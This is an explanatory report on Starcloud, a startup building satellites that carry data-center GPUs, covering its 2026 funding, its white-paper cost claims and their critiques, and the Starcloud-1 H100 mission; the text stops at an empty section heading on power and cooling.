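# Starcloud's $170 million raise at a $1.1 billion valuation for orbital data centers

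## The March 2026 deal and what an orbital data center is

Starcloud is a startup in Redmond, Washington, that builds satellites carrying data-center chips. On 30 March 2026 it announced that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. The venture firms Benchmark and EQT Ventures led the round, a Series A, which is usually a startup's first large investment after its seed money. The company said in its press release that it had raised $200 million since its founding in 2024 (Starcloud, 2026). At the time it had one satellite in orbit, Starcloud-1. As of May it had disclosed no revenue, according to Sacra's *SpaceX could capture orbital compute*.

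Starcloud raised another $250 million in August 2026, at a valuation of $2.3 billion, but by the start of December it had still launched only once. Its next two satellites have places on shared rockets in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*. The company has also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, to approve a constellation of 88,000 satellites. That request was still pending on 25 November, when the agency approved a rival plan from SpaceX and no others, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

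An orbital data center is one or more solar-powered satellites carrying servers that run computing jobs in space. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) lists plans ranging from a minimum of three satellites, for the Japanese company Space Compass, to one million, for SpaceX. Starcloud's planned 88,000 is the second-largest figure on the list.

### Data centers, chips and watts

A data center on the ground is a building full of computers, called servers, that store data and run programs, such as web search and chatbots, for people elsewhere. The operator has to provide electricity, cooling, and fast connections between the servers and to customers. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so using more power requires more cooling.

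Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw video-game images, which takes many simple calculations at once, and AI models need much the same kind of arithmetic. The most important GPUs for Starcloud are two Nvidia chips, the H100, which flew on Starcloud-1, and the newer Blackwell B200.

GPUs do two different jobs in AI, training and inference. An AI model consists largely of numbers, often many billions, and training sets them. The computers work through an enormous body of text or images, repeatedly checking the model's output against the data and adjusting the numbers slightly. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of GPUs weeks or months. The GPUs have to exchange results at every step, so one slow connection delays them all. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. A single request needs one GPU, or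 perhaps a few servers' worth, and different users' requests are independent, so an operator can spread them over machines that barely communicate.

The size of a data center is usually given in units of power. An H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, or somewhat more than a kilowatt (1,000 watts) with its share of the surrounding server, so one kilowatt is roughly one working GPU. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts. O'Callaghan (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* that one large building can draw hundreds of megawatts. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Hyperion, the site Meta is building in Louisiana, will need five gigawatts. The world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of global electricity, which is an average of about 47 gigawatts.

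Starcloud's plans cover both ends of this scale. Each of the two satellites due in 2027 has 8 kilowatts of power, enough for a handful of GPUs. The 88,000-satellite constellation would supply 20 gigawatts, more than a million times as much as those two together.

### Why anyone would leave the ground

The main reason is the wait for electricity. A new data center needs a grid connection, and in many places the grid operator has a long queue of applicants and too few lines or power stations to serve them. Starcloud said in its release that permitting and building data centers and energy projects on Earth takes up to five years. In parts of Britain and North America the wait is five to 15 years because of community opposition and permits as well as the queues, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026). The Next Web reported in August that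 63 percent of Europe's new data center capacity is going outside the five established hubs because of grid queues and land.

People living near data centers also object to their water use. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, and one site can use millions of liters a day. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's co-founder and chief executive, told O'Callaghan that orbit offers plentiful solar energy and no need to "boil off huge amounts of fresh water".

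The shortage is real, but it is not enough on its own to justify building in space. Developers who cannot wait for the grid can generate their own power. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) describes how Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis for this reason. OpenAI and Oracle have ordered large turbines for new campuses in Texas. Gas turbines now have a backlog of several years too, but Forethought, a research nonprofit, thinks energy is not a hard limit, because turbine makers can expand and companies can combine gas, solar panels and batteries at a premium. On that view, orbital data centers compete with off-grid data centers on Earth, and the length of the grid queue matters only insofar as it affects the price of going off-grid.

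Speed is a better argument for small projects than for large ones. Starcloud designed, built and launched its first satellite in 21 months, well under the five years it quotes for projects on the ground, but that satellite carried a single H100. Space Daily makes the same point about the whole field, arguing that a company that can launch sooner than it could get a grid connection still hasn't matched a hyperscale data center, the kind of giant site run by the largest cloud companies.

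Orbital data centers still need permits. SpaceX applied to the FCC in January 2026 and received a decision in ten months, which is quick compared with getting a grid connection. Starcloud applied in February and was still waiting in late November. Operators also need space on a rocket, and Johnston has said that "launch is pretty constrained right now".

Some buyers want orbital data centers for reasons that have little to do with electricity, such as security. A data center in orbit is hard to reach physically, and Forethought thinks it may be harder to steal data from. *Evaluating space based data center architectures* (2026), a paper from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, frames the question for the United States as partly whether secure computing in orbit is feasible at all. It describes China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, which has 12 working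 satellites, as part of a military and intelligence strategy. It also projects that orbital data centers will cost more than ground sites in the near term, so these buyers would be paying extra for security.

### What orbit gives and what it takes away

Starcloud wants to fly its constellation 600 to 850 km up in dawn-dusk orbits. These orbits pass near both poles and follow the line between day and night, crossing the equator at about six in the morning local time on one side of the Earth and six in the evening on the other. The pull of the Earth's slight bulge at the equator turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day. This matches the Earth's motion around the Sun, so the orbit keeps the same angle to the sunlight all year. The solar panels are always lit, apart from short passes through the Earth's shadow in some weeks.

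Forethought estimates that a solar panel in orbit yields three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground, where night, weather and the atmosphere reduce its output. A solar-powered data center on Earth also needs large batteries, and usually a backup gas plant, to run its servers at night and through cloudy weeks. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit needs far less storage and no grid connection. Johnston claims in the release that moving to space will "completely remove the energy bottleneck", but this goes further than those advantages support, because every panel still has to be built and launched.

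Against this, an operator gives up several things that a ground site gets cheaply.

On the ground, fans and pumps move heat from a data center's chips to the air outside. In orbit there is no air to carry heat away, so it can leave only as infrared light from a panel called a radiator. More heat requires a larger or hotter panel. Orbital data centers need no water, and SpacePolicyOnline gives the common explanation that space is cold, but the cold alone does not cool them.

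Technicians also can't replace failed chips in orbit as they would in a building, so the solar panels and radiators that served those chips go unused. Forethought assumes in its cost model that an orbital data center would lose about 9 percent of its computing power a year through failures, but its researchers say the true figure could be higher or lower.

Delivering servers to orbit also costs far more than trucking them to a building. Forethought estimates the current launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram, which the operator pays on the solar panels, radiators and frame as well as the chips. Whether computing in orbit can ever compete on cost depends mostly on how far that price falls.

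Finally, an orbital data center loses optical fiber, which connects the machines inside a ground data center and links the building to the internet. Satellites have to use radio or lasers instead. In May Starcloud agreed to buy laser terminals from SpaceX that carry up to 25 gigabits per second between satellites. The links that join one H100 to its neighbors inside an ordinary server carry thousands of gigabits per second, more than a hundred times as much. The difference hardly matters for inference, where a question and its answer may amount to a few kilobytes of text, but it severely limits training across many satellites. Forethought therefore expects orbital data centers to be confined to inference, at least early on. Starcloud did train a model aboard Starcloud-1, but that satellite carried only one GPU, so the training could not test links between satellites.

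### Two businesses with one name

Companies use "orbital data center" for two businesses with different customers and competitors. The first is computing for other satellites, in which the operator takes data that spacecraft have collected, processes it in orbit and sends down the result. The second is computing for Earth, in which the operator sells GPU time to people on the ground who could buy it from an ordinary data center instead.

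Computing for other satellites exists because cameras and radars in orbit produce more data than their owners can easily send to the ground. Ablimit Aili, who studies data-center cooling at Zhejiang University, told O'Callaghan that some satellites generate nearly 50 terabytes a day. Sending all of it down would require a constant 4.6 gigabits per second, but a satellite in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km) is in view of any one ground station for only minutes at a time. If software in orbit can pick out the few images that show where a wildfire is spreading, the owner needs to send down only those, and gets them sooner. The laser links that are too slow for training are fast enough for this. At 25 gigabits per second, an imaging satellite could send a day's 50 terabytes to a computing satellite in about four and a half hours, if both carry compatible terminals.

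In this business the price of a GPU-hour on the ground matters little, because the customer compares Starcloud's fee with the cost and delay of bringing down the raw data. Computing in orbit could therefore sell even at several times the ground price. But the market is small. Analysys Mason's *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer* forecasts 379 petabytes of data traffic connected with orbital data centers by 2035. If that is a yearly total, about 21 satellites would produce as much at Aili's 50 terabytes a day, which is enough for a useful niche but hardly for gigawatts of GPUs. Satellite owners may also put better chips on their own spacecraft and process the data themselves. Brian Weeden of The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organization, expects the biggest change to come from satellites that can do more on their own.

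Computing for Earth has no such limit, because the same demand is filling the queues for grid connections. But these customers have no reason to care where the GPU is, so the drawbacks of orbit count fully against an orbital operator. It has to match ground data centers on price and reliability, or offer capacity when nobody on the ground can.

Starcloud is pursuing both. Sacra, which researches private companies, expects Starcloud to earn revenue first from computing for other spacecraft, then from storage and cloud services for buyers on Earth who want their data under national control, and eventually from very large blocks of capacity for the big cloud companies. It considers the first the closest to commercial use. Not all the customers Starcloud has named for its next satellites fit clearly into one of these categories. Crusoe, a cloud company, would sell computing to its own clients.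 US government agencies want inference in orbit, which could belong to either business depending on whether the data comes from their satellites or from the ground.

The energy argument in the March announcement applies only to computing for customers on the ground. Sorting radar images on a satellite doesn't relieve any power grid, because that work wouldn't have required a new power station. The 20-gigawatt plan likewise makes sense only if customers on the ground buy most of the capacity. Starcloud's first sales may well come from computing for other satellites. Those sales would be good evidence that its hardware works and that someone will pay for it, but much weaker evidence about whether a GPU in orbit can undercut one on the ground.

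## 2024 to mid-2025: the company's founding and its first cost argument

Philip Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded Starcloud in January 2024 as Lumen Orbit. Johnston had worked at the consulting firm McKinsey on satellite projects for national space agencies, and had co-founded an e-commerce company, Opontia. Feilden, the chief technology officer, had spent a decade designing satellites at Airbus and Oxford Space Systems, specializing in solar arrays and other large structures that unfold in orbit. Oltean, the chief engineer, came from SpaceX's Starlink internet network, and before that had deployed language models on large GPU clusters at Microsoft, according to Y Combinator's *Starcloud🚀 Data Centers in Space*.

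Johnston traces the idea to a weekend trip, in about 2023, to the Texas site where SpaceX builds Starship, a very large rocket meant to become fully reusable. He said in *Greetings, Earthlings*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that the size of the factories convinced him launch prices would fall enormously. He and Feilden first considered space-based solar power, in which satellites collect sunlight and beam the energy to Earth. But most of the energy is lost on the way, and much of the rest would power data centers, so they asked whether they could launch the data centers instead.

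In March 2024 the company announced that it had raised $2.4 million from investors including Nebular, Caffeinated Capital and Plug & Play, according to Cosmic Log's *Lumen Orbit raises $2.4M to put data centers in space* (2024). Its first public plan was to fly about 300 satellites at an altitude of 315 km to process data from other satellites. Johnston told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that he expected to launch a demonstrator in May 2025, a full-scale prototype at the end of that year and a first group of eight satellites six months later. The demonstrator flew in November 2025.

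By September 2024 the main plan was to train AI models for customers on Earth. Johnston told Bisnow, in *Startup Says Space Data Centers Are The Answer To AI Power Crunch*, that an expected drop in launch prices had prompted the change, and that the satellite business would bring in revenue in the meantime. Rick Ward, who runs the rival space data center startup OrbitsEdge, thought Johnston's company was following a trend. "If it was 2021, people would be pitching crypto mining," he said.

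### Seed money and a new name

In the summer of 2024, Lumen Orbit went through Y Combinator, a program that funds young startups, coaches them for about three months and presents them to investors. The company then raised an $11 million seed round at a $40 million valuation, according to GeekWire's *Lumen Orbit, a Seattle-area startup that wants to put data centers*, published in December. More than 200 venture capitalists had contacted the company about the round. The venture firm NFX led it, joined by FUSE, Soma Capital and scout funds from Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia.

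In February 2025 the company, which then had five employees, raised another $10 million from earlier investors and several new firms, which Johnston declined to name at the time. These investors paid in advance for shares they would receive in a later round. The company changed its name to Starcloud after a challenge from Lumen Technologies, a telecommunications firm. "Apparently, Lumen Technologies has the right to 'Lumen' for data centers," Johnston told GeekWire.

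The three announced sums add up to $23.4 million. In December 2025 Johnston put the total at about $34 million, so the company seems to have raised roughly $10 million more without announcing it separately.

### The white paper of September 2024

In the company's white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*, Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024) argued that the largest AI models would soon need clusters of several gigawatts, which Western power grids could not supply in time. They proposed a single 5-gigawatt data center in a dawn-dusk orbit, with a solar array about 4 km by 4 km.

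The servers would travel in containers of up to 100 tons, each large enough to fill a rocket. Each container would hold about 300 racks drawing 120 kilowatts apiece, or roughly 40 megawatts, and would dock with a central spine through a single port for power, data and coolant. The containers would have to be within a few hundred meters of each other because GPUs constantly exchange data at high speed during training. Laser links would connect the structure to other satellite networks, and small spacecraft could carry up very large sets of training data on storage drives. When a container wore out or became obsolete, the operator would detach it and dock a new one.

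The paper then compared the cost of running one 40-megawatt cluster for ten years on the ground and in orbit.

| Item | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $140 million, at $0.04 per kilowatt-hour | $2 million for the solar array |
| Launch | None | $5 million for one launch carrying servers, solar panels and radiators |
| Energy for cooling | $7 million, at 5% of power use | No figure; "more efficient cooling architecture" |
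| Water | 1.7 million tons, at 0.5 liters per kilowatt-hour; no price given | None |
| Building or satellite body | About equal | About equal |
| Backup power | $20 million | None |
| Radiation shielding | None | $1.2 million, at 1 kg per kilowatt and $30 per kg to launch |
| Chips and all other hardware | About equal | About equal |
| Total | $167 million | $8.2 million |

The authors concluded that they could supply energy for about $0.002 per kilowatt-hour, one twenty-second of the average US wholesale price they cited.

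The company revised the paper without changing its date. The first version described cooling as "the most significant technical challenge" and named Starship and Blue Origin's New Glenn among the rockets that would make the plan possible. The later version names no rocket in its launch section and replaces the remark about cooling with a calculation of how much heat a radiator can shed. Both versions have the same totals in the cost table.

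### Testing the comparison

The figures for a data center on the ground are reasonable. A 40-megawatt cluster uses 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours in ten years, which costs $140 million at $0.04 per kilowatt-hour. That price is slightly below the US wholesale average of $0.045 that the paper cites, and a higher price would make orbit compare more favorably.

The $8.2 million excludes everything that the authors expected to cost the same in orbit and on the ground, so it isn't the price of a whole data center, although critics often took it as one. The largest omission is the chips. At about one GPU per kilowatt, the cluster would hold some 40,000, and at $25,000 each they would cost $1 billion. The claimed saving of $159 million would then be about 16 percent of the chip bill, which is still a lot of money but far from the twentyfold advantage the totals suggest.

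It also means that a small difference in how long chips last could matter more than the electricity. Johnston has since told Sequoia Capital that a failure rate 10 percent higher than on Earth "would basically wipe out all of the savings from the energy".

Omitting the satellite body is also questionable. The paper assumes the body would cost about as much as a building but gives no figure for either, and the table has no line for making the radiators. In an October 2024 review of the paper, Data Center Dynamics' *Lumen Orbit raises more than $10m for AI training data centers* questioned whether the calculation covered the spine and found no allowance for insurance or the cost of avoiding other objects in orbit. The company declined to comment.

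The white paper's cost estimate for the solar array starts from a price of $0.03 per watt, which covers only the cells and comes from a document about panels for solar farms on the ground. But the array's low weight depends on a different product, silicon cells less than 25 micrometers thick that fold up for launch. Data Center Dynamics cited the European Space Agency as saying that a bare cell would degrade within days in orbit, which is why most arrays have a thin glass cover. According to the white paper, its thin cells repair radiation damage when moderately warm and don't need glass. The largest array in space at the time, on the International Space Station, produced about 120 kilowatts, less than 1/300 of what the cluster would need.

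### The launch price and the number of launches

The most important assumption is the launch price. The paper assumes that a reusable heavy rocket will eventually carry 100 tons for $5 million, which it gives as about $30 per kilogram instead of the correct $50. The error barely affects the result, but using the prices customers were paying would change it greatly. Data Center Dynamics put the price on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy at about $1,520 per kilogram, and Bisnow reported that Lumen Orbit would pay more than $6,500 per kilogram to launch its first two prototypes. At the Falcon Heavy price, launching the 100 tons and the shielding would cost $213 million, more than the paper's total cost for the data center on the ground.

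Starship could greatly reduce launch prices. Data Center Dynamics considered $150 per kilogram possible even if SpaceX used each rocket only once, and $10 to $30 if it could reuse both stages and build them cheaply, but said there was no guarantee or clear timetable for this. Carbon Trust's *Data centres in space leave the planet to save the planet* used $90 million per Starship launch, 18 times the white paper's figure.

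The number of launches is just as doubtful. The table includes the cost of one, but according to the paper's own account elsewhere, the solar panels and radiators would need about as many launches as the servers, for a total of two per 40 megawatts. Even two looks too few, because dividing 100 tons among 300 racks allows 333 kg for each, and a standard rack of the Nvidia type the paper uses as its model weighs well over a ton. The shielding adds another 40 tons.

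In June 2025 the blogger angadh calculated in *Feasibility Analysis of Starcloud's $8.2 Million Space Data Centre* that the cluster would take up to 22 launches, including four for the solar arrays and four for the radiators. The solar figure is based on the space station's arrays, which are much heavier per watt than the thin cells in the white paper, so it may well be too high for a new design.

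The table below shows how weight affects the launch price at which a data center in orbit would cost the same $167 million as one on the ground. The white paper's other figures are unchanged. Mass per kilowatt is the total mass divided by the electrical power. The third row uses Johnston's 2026 description of Starcloud-3, the satellite that Starcloud now plans to build in large numbers.

| Design for 40 megawatts | Mass launched | Mass per kilowatt | Break-even launch price |
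|---|---|---|---|
| One full launch plus shielding, as in the white paper's table | 140 tons | 3.5 kg | About $1,180 per kg |
| Two full launches plus shielding, as its text implies | 240 tons | 6 kg | About $690 per kg |
| 200 Starcloud-3 satellites | 600 tons | 15 kg | About $275 per kg |
| 22 full launches, angadh's upper figure | 2,200 tons | 55 kg | About $75 per kg |

Orbital data centers are cheaper in every row at a launch price of $30 per kilogram, and in none at the Falcon Heavy price. Johnston has replied to his critics in much the same way, telling Sequoia Capital that anyone who doesn't expect launch prices to fall should consider Starcloud "a terrible business".

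He now puts the break-even price at around $500 per kilogram. That is higher than the $275 in the third row partly because he compares orbit with a new solar-powered site on Earth, whose owner has to pay for land and batteries, rather than with grid electricity at $0.04. Google's researchers set a stricter target for their own design, under $200 per kilogram by 2035, according to Scientific American.

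All these figures are for ten years of operation with no replacements. Johnston expects the chips to last five or six years, so a ten-year comparison should include a second set and, for orbit, the launches to deliver it. The white paper includes plans for replacement containers, but the cost table omits their cost.

### Other objections from engineers

Spaceflight commentator Scott Manley also doubted the numbers in September 2024. He expected higher costs for cooling, communications and mass-producing the parts, and said he would be "completely unsurprised" if the company failed. Ward accepted many of the technical claims but wanted to know how soon the savings would repay the cost of building and launching; three to five years would make sense to him. Johnston told Bisnow that space data centers were "a complete inevitability below a certain launch-cost threshold". This answers the objection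 about launch costs but not those about hardware costs.

A space roboticist commenting on the Hacker News thread *Starcloud can't put a data centre in space at $8.2M* pointed out that even the blogger's estimate left out the equipment needed to replace failed parts. The commenter thought this would require automatic docking and a robot arm on rails that could reach every card in every server. The white paper's plan to replace whole containers would avoid the need for such a robot, but the operator would then have to discard working servers along with the broken ones, or leave the broken ones in place until there were enough to justify a launch.

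The paper also promised environmental benefits, citing a European study called ASCEND. Bennett, who led the computer maker HPE's work on the study, told IT Brew in *The future of data centers is above the clouds* (2024) that people often forget the "hidden cost" of carbon dioxide from rocket launches. The benefit depends heavily on which grid would power a data center on Earth. Carbon Trust estimated that a 5-gigawatt data center on the US grid would cause 13.5 million tonnes of emissions a year, more than all the launches for an orbital one, but that the same data center would cause almost none on a mostly renewable grid like those in the Nordic countries.

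### From one structure to many satellites

In February 2025, Starcloud still described solar arrays up to 4 km wide. By December, Johnston was describing tens of thousands of separate satellites, linked by lasers, that would follow one another around the Earth. In 2026 he said that each Starcloud-3 would supply about 200 kilowatts and weigh about three tons, and that 50 would fit on a Starship. One launch would therefore carry 10 megawatts, a quarter of what the white paper's table assumed.

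The company dropped the single structure because it dropped large-scale training as its first market. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that training a leading model in orbit would take a structure as powerful as the largest data center on Earth, perhaps 300 megawatts. By the time anyone could assemble one, he said, the largest on Earth might be ten times bigger. He now expects nearly all AI work to be inference, which small separate satellites can do. He also said the company had shown the docked structure in its first video so that people wouldn't say training in space was impossible. In 2024, though, training was the main proposal and appeared in the title of the white paper and the first line of the Y Combinator pitch.

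Separate satellites need no spine and no assembly in orbit, and one satellite's failure can't disable the rest. But they lack two advantages that the white paper claimed for large containers. Larger containers need less shielding per chip, because volume grows faster than surface area. Operators can also replace them, whereas Johnston expects no robotic maintenance for at least the first few generations of satellites. Starcloud plans instead to include spare capacity and let each satellite burn up in the atmosphere at the end of its chips' useful life.

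## November 2025 onward: Starcloud-1 and the first H100 in orbit

Starcloud-1 reached orbit on 2 November 2025, carrying the first Nvidia H100 to fly in space. The satellite weighs 60 kg and is about the size of a small fridge. It was one of 18 payloads on a SpaceX Falcon 9 from Cape Canaveral, according to Payload's *Space Station, Data Center Tech Launches on Bandwagon-4*. It separated from the rocket 73 minutes after liftoff.

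The mission cost about $2 million including launch, according to Summify's *Building the First Data Centers in Space*, an automated summary of a Y Combinator interview with Johnston. Large aerospace contractors had quoted $75 million to $100 million for something similar. Launch was probably a small part of the cost, since sending up 60 kg would cost about $390,000 at the $6,500 per kilogram that Bisnow reported in 2024.

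Starcloud-1 is not in the dawn-dusk orbit that the company wants for its constellation, because it launched as a rideshare payload and had to go where the rocket was going. It flew on a mission in SpaceX's Bandwagon series, which goes to mid-inclination orbits, while the Transporter series goes to higher inclinations, according to Spaceflight Now's *Commercial space station demo, data center precursor launch on SpaceX Bandwagon-4 mission*. SONIK's *STARCLOUD-1*, a page from a network of radio ground stations, lists the satellite at about 500 km up, in an orbit tilted 45.4 degrees to the equator. It circles the Earth every 95 minutes and can spend up to about 36 of those minutes in shadow, when its solar panels produce no power.

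An outside manufacturer built the satellite's body, according to Summify's *Inside The Startup Launching AI Data Centers Into Space*. The manufacturer may have been Astro Digital, but the evidence is weak. Goraka's *Starcloud Achieves First Orbital AI Model Training with Nvidia H100 GPU* calls the body a "Corvus-Micro platform", and Nanosats Database's *Ignis Spacecraft* shows an Astro Digital satellite with a Corvus body. But Goraka's article gets the orbit wrong, so it may also be wrong about the body.

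### Housing and cooling the chip

The H100 was one of five Nvidia GPUs on board. Another, an A6000, failed during launch. Starcloud's engineers cut 80 percent of the H100's mass, Johnston said in MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in December 2025. They removed the casing, the heat sinks and the converter that turns alternating current into direct current. The converter was unnecessary in orbit because solar panels and batteries already supply direct current.

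They then submerged the GPU, its motherboard and its power system in a phase-change material, which absorbs heat by melting. The material's temperature barely rises until all of it has melted, so the chip can briefly produce heat much faster than the satellite can radiate it. The chip then has to stop, or slow down a great deal, while the heat escapes and the material solidifies again. To test this on the ground, the team put components in ice baths and warmed them with heat guns.

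Starcloud doesn't appear to have published what the material is or how much the satellite carries. Paraffin wax, a common choice, absorbs about 200 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts, so 10 kg could absorb a kilowatt of heat for about half an hour.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the system can't run continuously and was "merely just to prove how this works". The next satellite will instead pump liquid past its chips and out to a large radiator that unfolds in orbit. Starcloud-1 could show that an H100 survives launch and computes in space, but not test the cooling a commercial satellite needs.

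### How long the H100 can run

Electricity also limits the chip. Johnston told MCJ that Starcloud-1 draws one kilowatt at its peak but is "running on batteries a lot of the time". He also said that Starcloud-2 would generate 100 times as much power as Starcloud-1, a ratio GeekWire also reported. He described Starcloud-2 as a 10-kilowatt satellite at the time, but as an 8-kilowatt one by May 2026, according to SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*. Dividing either figure by 100 suggests that Starcloud-1 generates only 80 to 100 watts, while an H100 can draw up to 700.

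This is an inference from round numbers, and Starcloud may have meant the ratio loosely. But it fits a satellite that depends on its batteries, and it gives a rough idea of how much work the chip can do. An average supply of 80 to 100 watts could support a one-kilowatt load 8 to 10 percent of the time, which is eight or nine minutes per orbit, or about two hours a day.

The true figure could be lower, because the radio and the satellite's own computer need power too. If the panels produce 80 to 100 watts only in full sunlight, time in shadow could reduce the total by more than a third. But engineers can cap an H100's power, which would let it run longer at a lower speed.

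The small power supply probably also explains why the satellite doesn't need a large radiator. At room temperature, a square meter of its outer surface radiates several hundred watts, enough for the average load but not the peak.

Johnston has acknowledged that the system is small. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, he said that "calling it a data center is a stretch" and that it was more accurately the first satellite with data-center-grade GPUs.

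### Gemma and NanoGPT

Starcloud announced its first results on 10 December 2025, five weeks after launch. The satellite had run a ready-made language model and trained a much smaller one from scratch.

The ready-made model was Gemma, one of a family that Google lets anyone download. Starcloud prompted it for a witty first statement as "the very first AI running in space", and it produced a greeting to "Earthlings" that became the headline for much of the coverage. Gemma was not the first, because the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had run a language model on the International Space Station in 2024.

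Many accounts wrongly call the model Gemini. Starcloud says on its mission page that the satellite ran "a version of Gemini", Johnston has used the same words in interviews, and The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres* repeated them. Gemini is Google's commercial family of models, which it does not offer for download. NVIDIA's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space*, published before the launch, named Gemma as the model that Starcloud planned to run, and the model's first message identified it as Gemma. Starcloud's mission page also quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads the Google laboratory behind both families, congratulating the company on using "our highly efficient open source Gemma models".

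Neither that page nor GeekWire's report gives the model's size. The Gemma 3 models then available had from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Any of them would fit in a single H100's memory, so the test could have been easy or fairly demanding.

Starcloud trained NanoGPT on the complete works of Shakespeare. NanoGPT is a short program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that people use to learn how language models work. The trained model answered questions in a sort of Shakespearean English, and GeekWire gave the example "They can it like you from me speak."

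Karpathy's own Shakespeare example trains a model with about 10 million parameters in about three minutes on an A100, the H100's predecessor. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, took roughly 60 million times as much arithmetic. Training today's leading models takes far more.

Starcloud may have used larger settings than Karpathy's example, but probably not much larger. The same program can train a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which takes about four days on eight A100s. A single H100 would need a few hundred hours. At about two hours a day, Starcloud-1 could have run its H100 for fewer than 100 hours between its launch and the announcement.

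The training run shows that an H100 in orbit can make the repeated adjustments that training requires without an error spoiling the result. It provides little evidence about whether anyone could train a commercial model there. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2025) treats the successful operation of a data-center GPU in orbit, rather than the training, as the real milestone.

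Starcloud also planned to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on new data for a particular task. Its mission page mentions only the Gemma and NanoGPT runs, and the company does not seem to have announced a fine-tuning result.

Everything known about these runs comes from Starcloud. The company released the first message and the sample of Shakespearean text. Karpathy and Hassabis publicly congratulated it, but neither said he had checked the satellite's data. There is no particular reason to doubt the runs took place, since an H100 can easily handle both models. But outsiders can't tell how long the jobs took, how many attempts they needed or how often errors occurred.

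### Radar images and military work

The more practical job was to analyze images from Capella Space, a US company whose satellites use synthetic-aperture radar. The satellites send out radio pulses and combine the echoes collected along their path into a detailed picture, even at night or through cloud. Johnston said in one interview that such a satellite collects five gigabytes of data per second, and in another about ten.

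In December 2025 he said this work was about to start. By the end of March 2026, The Next Web was reporting that Starcloud was processing Capella's data in orbit and called this work the company's first commercial use. That spring, Johnston said Starcloud had been the first to do "high-powered inference" on such data in space. The company has not said how many images the satellite analyzed, what the software was looking for or how accurate it was.

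It is also unclear how the images reached Starcloud-1. Johnston has described laser links as a feature of the second satellite, so the first probably received Capella's data by radio from a ground station or carried it from launch. If so, the images were already on Earth. Such a test can show that the GPU analyzes them correctly, but not that customers can avoid waiting for data to reach the ground, which Johnston told GeekWire can take days.

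Johnston also told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud-1 was already running workloads for military customers. He didn't name them or say what they paid.

### "100 times more powerful"

Starcloud says its H100 is 100 times more powerful than any GPU or AI computer previously in space. NVIDIA made the same claim before the launch, and most coverage has repeated it. Neither company names the earlier computer it used for comparison, and the ratio depends heavily on which one it was.

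Depending on the version, an H100 can perform 1,500 to 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a common measure for inference. Many earlier satellites carried small, low-power processors, such as the Jetson modules that Nvidia makes for robots and drones. The Next Web mentions one that the startup Aethero launched in 2025. The H100 is more than 100 times as fast as the smallest recent Jetson, but only about a dozen times as fast as the largest.

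The claim does not hold for the most capable earlier machines. Data Center Frontier compared the H100 with the general-purpose computers on the International Space Station. One of these, HPE's Spaceborne Computer-2, arrived in 2021 with an Nvidia T4, a GPU made for data centers. The T4 performs 130 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the H100 is 12 to 15 times as fast.

China's Three-Body Computing Constellation comes even closer. Its first 12 satellites launched in May 2025, six months before Starcloud-1, and each has a stated speed of 744 trillion operations per second. If that figure also refers to 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 is only two to three times as fast as the computer on one of these satellites, and slower than all 12 together. According to Forethought, the satellites have also run a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.

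These are all peak speeds, which Starcloud-1 can reach only in short bursts. If its H100 runs 8 percent of the time, it does only eight times as much work in a day as a small computer that runs constantly at a hundredth of its speed. The H100 was still probably the fastest single chip in orbit when it arrived, and it runs the same software as the GPUs in ordinary data centers. That compatibility may matter more to customers than the exact speed advantage, because they don't have to rewrite their programs for a specialized space processor.

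### After a year in orbit

Starcloud-1 was still in orbit and transmitting a year after launch. SONIK's stations tried to observe it 74 times in the 30 days to early November 2026 and succeeded 64 percent of the time, most recently receiving data on 7 November. The *STARCLOUD-1* entry in SatNOGS, a database run by radio amateurs, lists the satellite as operational, with 5,923 orbits completed by 26 November. SatNOGS volunteers have not yet written a decoder for the satellite, so the lack of decoded data there over the previous 30 days does not indicate a fault.

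Reports of the signals come from independent listeners, so they are better evidence than the company's announcements. The signals show that the satellite has power and a working radio, but not whether the H100 still works, because the satellite could keep transmitting for years after its GPUs failed.

The only account of the chip's performance comes from Johnston. He told Sequoia Capital earlier in 2026 that no problem with the H100 had yet required a restart, and that the power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention. He did not say how many hours the chip had run. At two hours a day, it would run for the equivalent of about 30 continuous days in a full year, although radiation reaches it whether or not it is switched on. Starcloud wants its later satellites to run almost continuously for five or six years.

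## Powering and cooling GPUs in orbit

Starcloud-1 could rely on batteries for power and a melting material to absorb heat because its H100 ran only in short bursts. A satellite that computes continuously has to collect power as fast as its chips use it and shed heat as fast as they produce it. Both rates depend on the area of its solar panels and radiators, so these largely determine the satellite's size and weight.

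### From sunlight to the chip

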